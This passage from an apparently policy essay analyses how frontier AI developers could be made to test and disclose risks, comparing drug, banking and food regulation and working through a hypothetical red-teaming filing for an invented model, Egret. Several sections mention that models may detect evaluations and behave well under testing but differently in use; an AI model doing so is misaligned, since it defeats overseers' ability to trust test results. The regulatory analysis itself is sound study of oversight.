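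Economic theory offers a reason to expect the opposite. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) show that companies may investigate their products less if they have to reveal what they find. Under voluntary disclosure, a company can run a test and keep quiet about a bad result.

Say that a test of Heron would cost $1 million. There is an 80% chance of a good result, which would bring in $3 million of extra business, and a 20% chance of a bad result, which would cost the developer $15 million if it became public. If disclosure is voluntary, the expected gain from running the test is

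0.8 × $3 million − $1 million = $1.4 million.

If the developer must disclose whatever it finds, the figure becomes

0.8 × $3 million − 0.2 × $15 million − $1 million = −$1.6 million,

so it doesn't run the test. (Silence protects the developer only if customers can't tell whether it ran the test. Otherwise they would assume the worst.)

In theory, strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, would remove the problem. Polinsky and Shavell find that companies are then indifferent about revealing risks, so voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect. Strict liability is unlikely to work for catastrophes, because the harm could be many times greater than the developer's assets.

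A duty to test, like the EU's, is a better solution, but a developer that fears a bad result could still comply by running an easy test. Disclosing the methods would show that the test was easy. Requiring both testing and disclosure of methods works much better than requiring either alone.

The power to refuse approval may give companies a stronger incentive to test than disclosure does. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator can keep a drug off the market. The companies also expect to need approval for later drugs, so they have a reason to keep a good reputation with the regulator. A frontier developer that releases several models a year would have a similar reason, but only if the government could block a release.

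### Who should choose the tests

Coglianese and Crum would let developers plan their own tests under active supervision. They compare this to keeping a dog on a leash, where the dog can explore as long as someone holds the other end. A developer would document what its system is for and how it might fail, then test and control those risks, check whether the controls worked, and revise the plan.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road at night 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software failed to classify her correctly. The backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. An accident count could have revealed the problem only after somebody was hurt.

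They don't think a planning rule guarantees good results, and they warn that companies will comply only superficially unless someone audits them. They would also supervise systems with a bad record more closely, for instance by requiring more disclosure of test results. For well-understood dangers they accept fixed rules, such as a law requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves. Their case for planning rules relies partly on the studies of pollution plans and juice safety, and the juice study is the less convincing of the two.

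Hadfield and Clark would give the choice of tests to licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcome, such as high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make biological weapons. Private regulators would work out how to test for it, and each developer would have to hire one. They would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government could suspend the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would attract engineers and investors to the work of building better tests. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.)

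Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to sustain this competition. With six developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about half its income, which would give it a strong reason to be lenient. They also cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings of what happens when governments don't supervise private checkers properly.

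The example of biological weapons raises a further difficulty, because the government can't directly observe whether a private regulator has lowered the risk of an attack that has never happened. Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts assess the private regulators' systems and performance, so the government would have to examine methods after all. Their proposal makes much more sense for self-driving car accidents, which are common enough to count.

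Hadfield also supports a national registry, which wouldn't require any particular tests. A developer would tell the government in confidence how it had tested a model and what it knew about the risks. Commercial customers would have to check that the model was registered, so the government could quickly cut off its use by suspending the registration.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the government test models itself. It also proposes federal minimum standards and a standing team of inspectors like the ones the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks. The proposals would cover only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

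ARI argues that testing and inspection find different failures. Government testers might discover that Heron had crossed a danger threshold and that its developer had done nothing about it, while inspectors might discover that the developer had never run the tests it promised. The government could later license private organisations to check whether developers follow their own frameworks, but it would always judge for itself whether the frameworks were adequate. Developers would pay these organisations through a fund run by the regulator, and no organisation could get more than a set share of its income from any one developer.

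ARI also supports reporting some numbers. Under its proposal, developers would report every quarter, in confidence, how much of their computing power they devote to automated AI research and what share of the AI's work a person has reviewed. ARI prefers these figures to developers' own estimates of how much human labour the AI has replaced, because an inspector can check them against records.

Of these proposals, ARI's deals best with Fryer's objection, since the government would collect some of the evidence itself. The proposal's weakness is staffing. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, so the government could run short of competence before capacity, the reverse of what ARI expects.

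### Where the comparison with other industries fails

There are too few frontier developers for a study like the one on water suppliers, but their small number makes them easier to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval rules may depend partly on an industry having only a few large companies, because a regulator can then identify them and see what they are doing.

AI also changes much faster than food. Pasteurising juice kills as many germs now as it did 20 years ago, but a test that was hard for one model may be trivial for the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that food safety rests on more than a century of research and argues that frontier AI needs at least as much investment in far less time. A model can also change after testing, because customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, whereas a drug remains the same molecule. Even a model that the developer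 decides not to release poses more risk than a failed drug, because someone could steal its weights.

The size and rarity of the harms make it harder to learn from mistakes. Contaminated juice makes people ill often enough for a regulator to see whether a rule is working and correct it, but a regulator could not responsibly wait for attacks to learn how to improve a rule on biological weapons.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) is more optimistic about the comparison with banking, arguing that frontier AI can borrow the buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses that regulators built after 2008, as long as someone translates them explicitly. Stress tests and coordinated responses seem to translate fairly well. Buffers are harder, because a bank can cover a loss with capital, but money in reserve can't undo the release of a virus. A buffer for AI would have to be something other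 than money, such as a wide margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous.

Finally, an AI model, unlike bacteria in a laboratory, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Carpenter and Ezell cite concerns that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Volkswagen's cars did this too, but people at Volkswagen knew about the software and could have disclosed it, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model can detect tests.

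These differences weaken some of the evidence more than the rest. The fall in water violations is a poor guide to how much disclosure would reduce harm from AI. But the behaviour of auditors who depend on the companies they audit, or of bankers who save money by underestimating a risk, has little to do with pollution or lending in particular. AI developers and their evaluators would face much the same temptations.

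### One filing, read four ways

Six months after releasing Egret, another invented model, its developer reports to the regulator that it has recorded no incidents and that Egret refused 98% of dangerous requests. The score comes from 40 hours of red-teaming, in which testers made 500 attempts to get dangerous help and Egret refused 490. Egret had no tools during the test, although customers can let it search the web and run code.

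An official who sees only the numbers doesn't know whether the developers of Egret and Heron ran similar tests. Heron had four incidents and refused 97%, so the official might reasonably think that Egret is safer, and be mistaken. Egret's lack of incidents is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, it is consistent with a true rate of up to about six a year, even if its developer would have noticed every incident. If the developer notices only half, the true rate could be as high as 12.

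An official who sees only the methods learns that the test was short and left out the tools. That is enough to reject any claim that Egret is safe when it can run code. It also shows that even a perfect result wouldn't have been very reassuring. If testers need 100 hours on average to find a certain kind of weakness, and are equally likely to find it in any hour, the chance of missing it in 40 hours is

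e^(−40/100) ≈ 0.67.

In 240 hours, the chance of missing it would be about 9%. But this official does not know that ten attempts succeeded, and might treat Egret the same way if 200 had succeeded.

With both, the official can divide 40 hours by ten successes and see that the testers got dangerous help about once every four hours. Despite the 98% refusal rate, a person with a free afternoon could probably get past Egret's refusals without giving it any tools. The description should also make clear whether the ten successes came from one trick in ten wordings, which might be easy to fix, or from ten separate weaknesses.

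A repeat test can show whether the developer reported the score honestly. The official picks 100 of the 500 recorded attempts at random and runs them again on the same version of Egret. If Egret really refuses 98% of such attempts, six or more of the 100 would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. If it refuses 90%, six or more would succeed about 94% of the time. A day's work would usually expose a large exaggeration, if the developer kept a record of every attempt. An outside team could then spend 240 hours attacking Egret with Egret's tools switched on, to find out what the developer's test had missed.

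The costs below are based on a rate of $200 an hour for everyone's time. They include the time the developer spends preparing the filing and the time the official spends reading it, but not computing or security.

| What the regulator gets | What it learns | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers alone | Egret refused most requests; the developer knows of no incidents | 10 | $2,000 |
| Methods alone | The test was short and left out the tools | 100 | $20,000 |
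| Both | Testers without tools got dangerous help about every four hours | 110 | $22,000 |
| Both, with a repeat test | Whether the score is honest, and how Egret behaves with tools | 440 | $88,000 |

Once the regulator has the methods, leaving out the metrics would save only $2,000. The repeat test quadruples the total cost to $88,000, but that is still less than 0.02% of the revenue of a developer that has just reached California's $500 million threshold. Tests that need a laboratory would cost much more. In either case, the regulator may have more trouble finding experts than money.

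The repeat test doesn't check the claim of zero incidents; someone would have to search Egret's logs to do that. It also can't rule out that Egret recognises tests. If Egret does, the outside team may see the same caution that the developer saw, and the regulator would then have paid $88,000 to confirm a score that doesn't hold in ordinary use.
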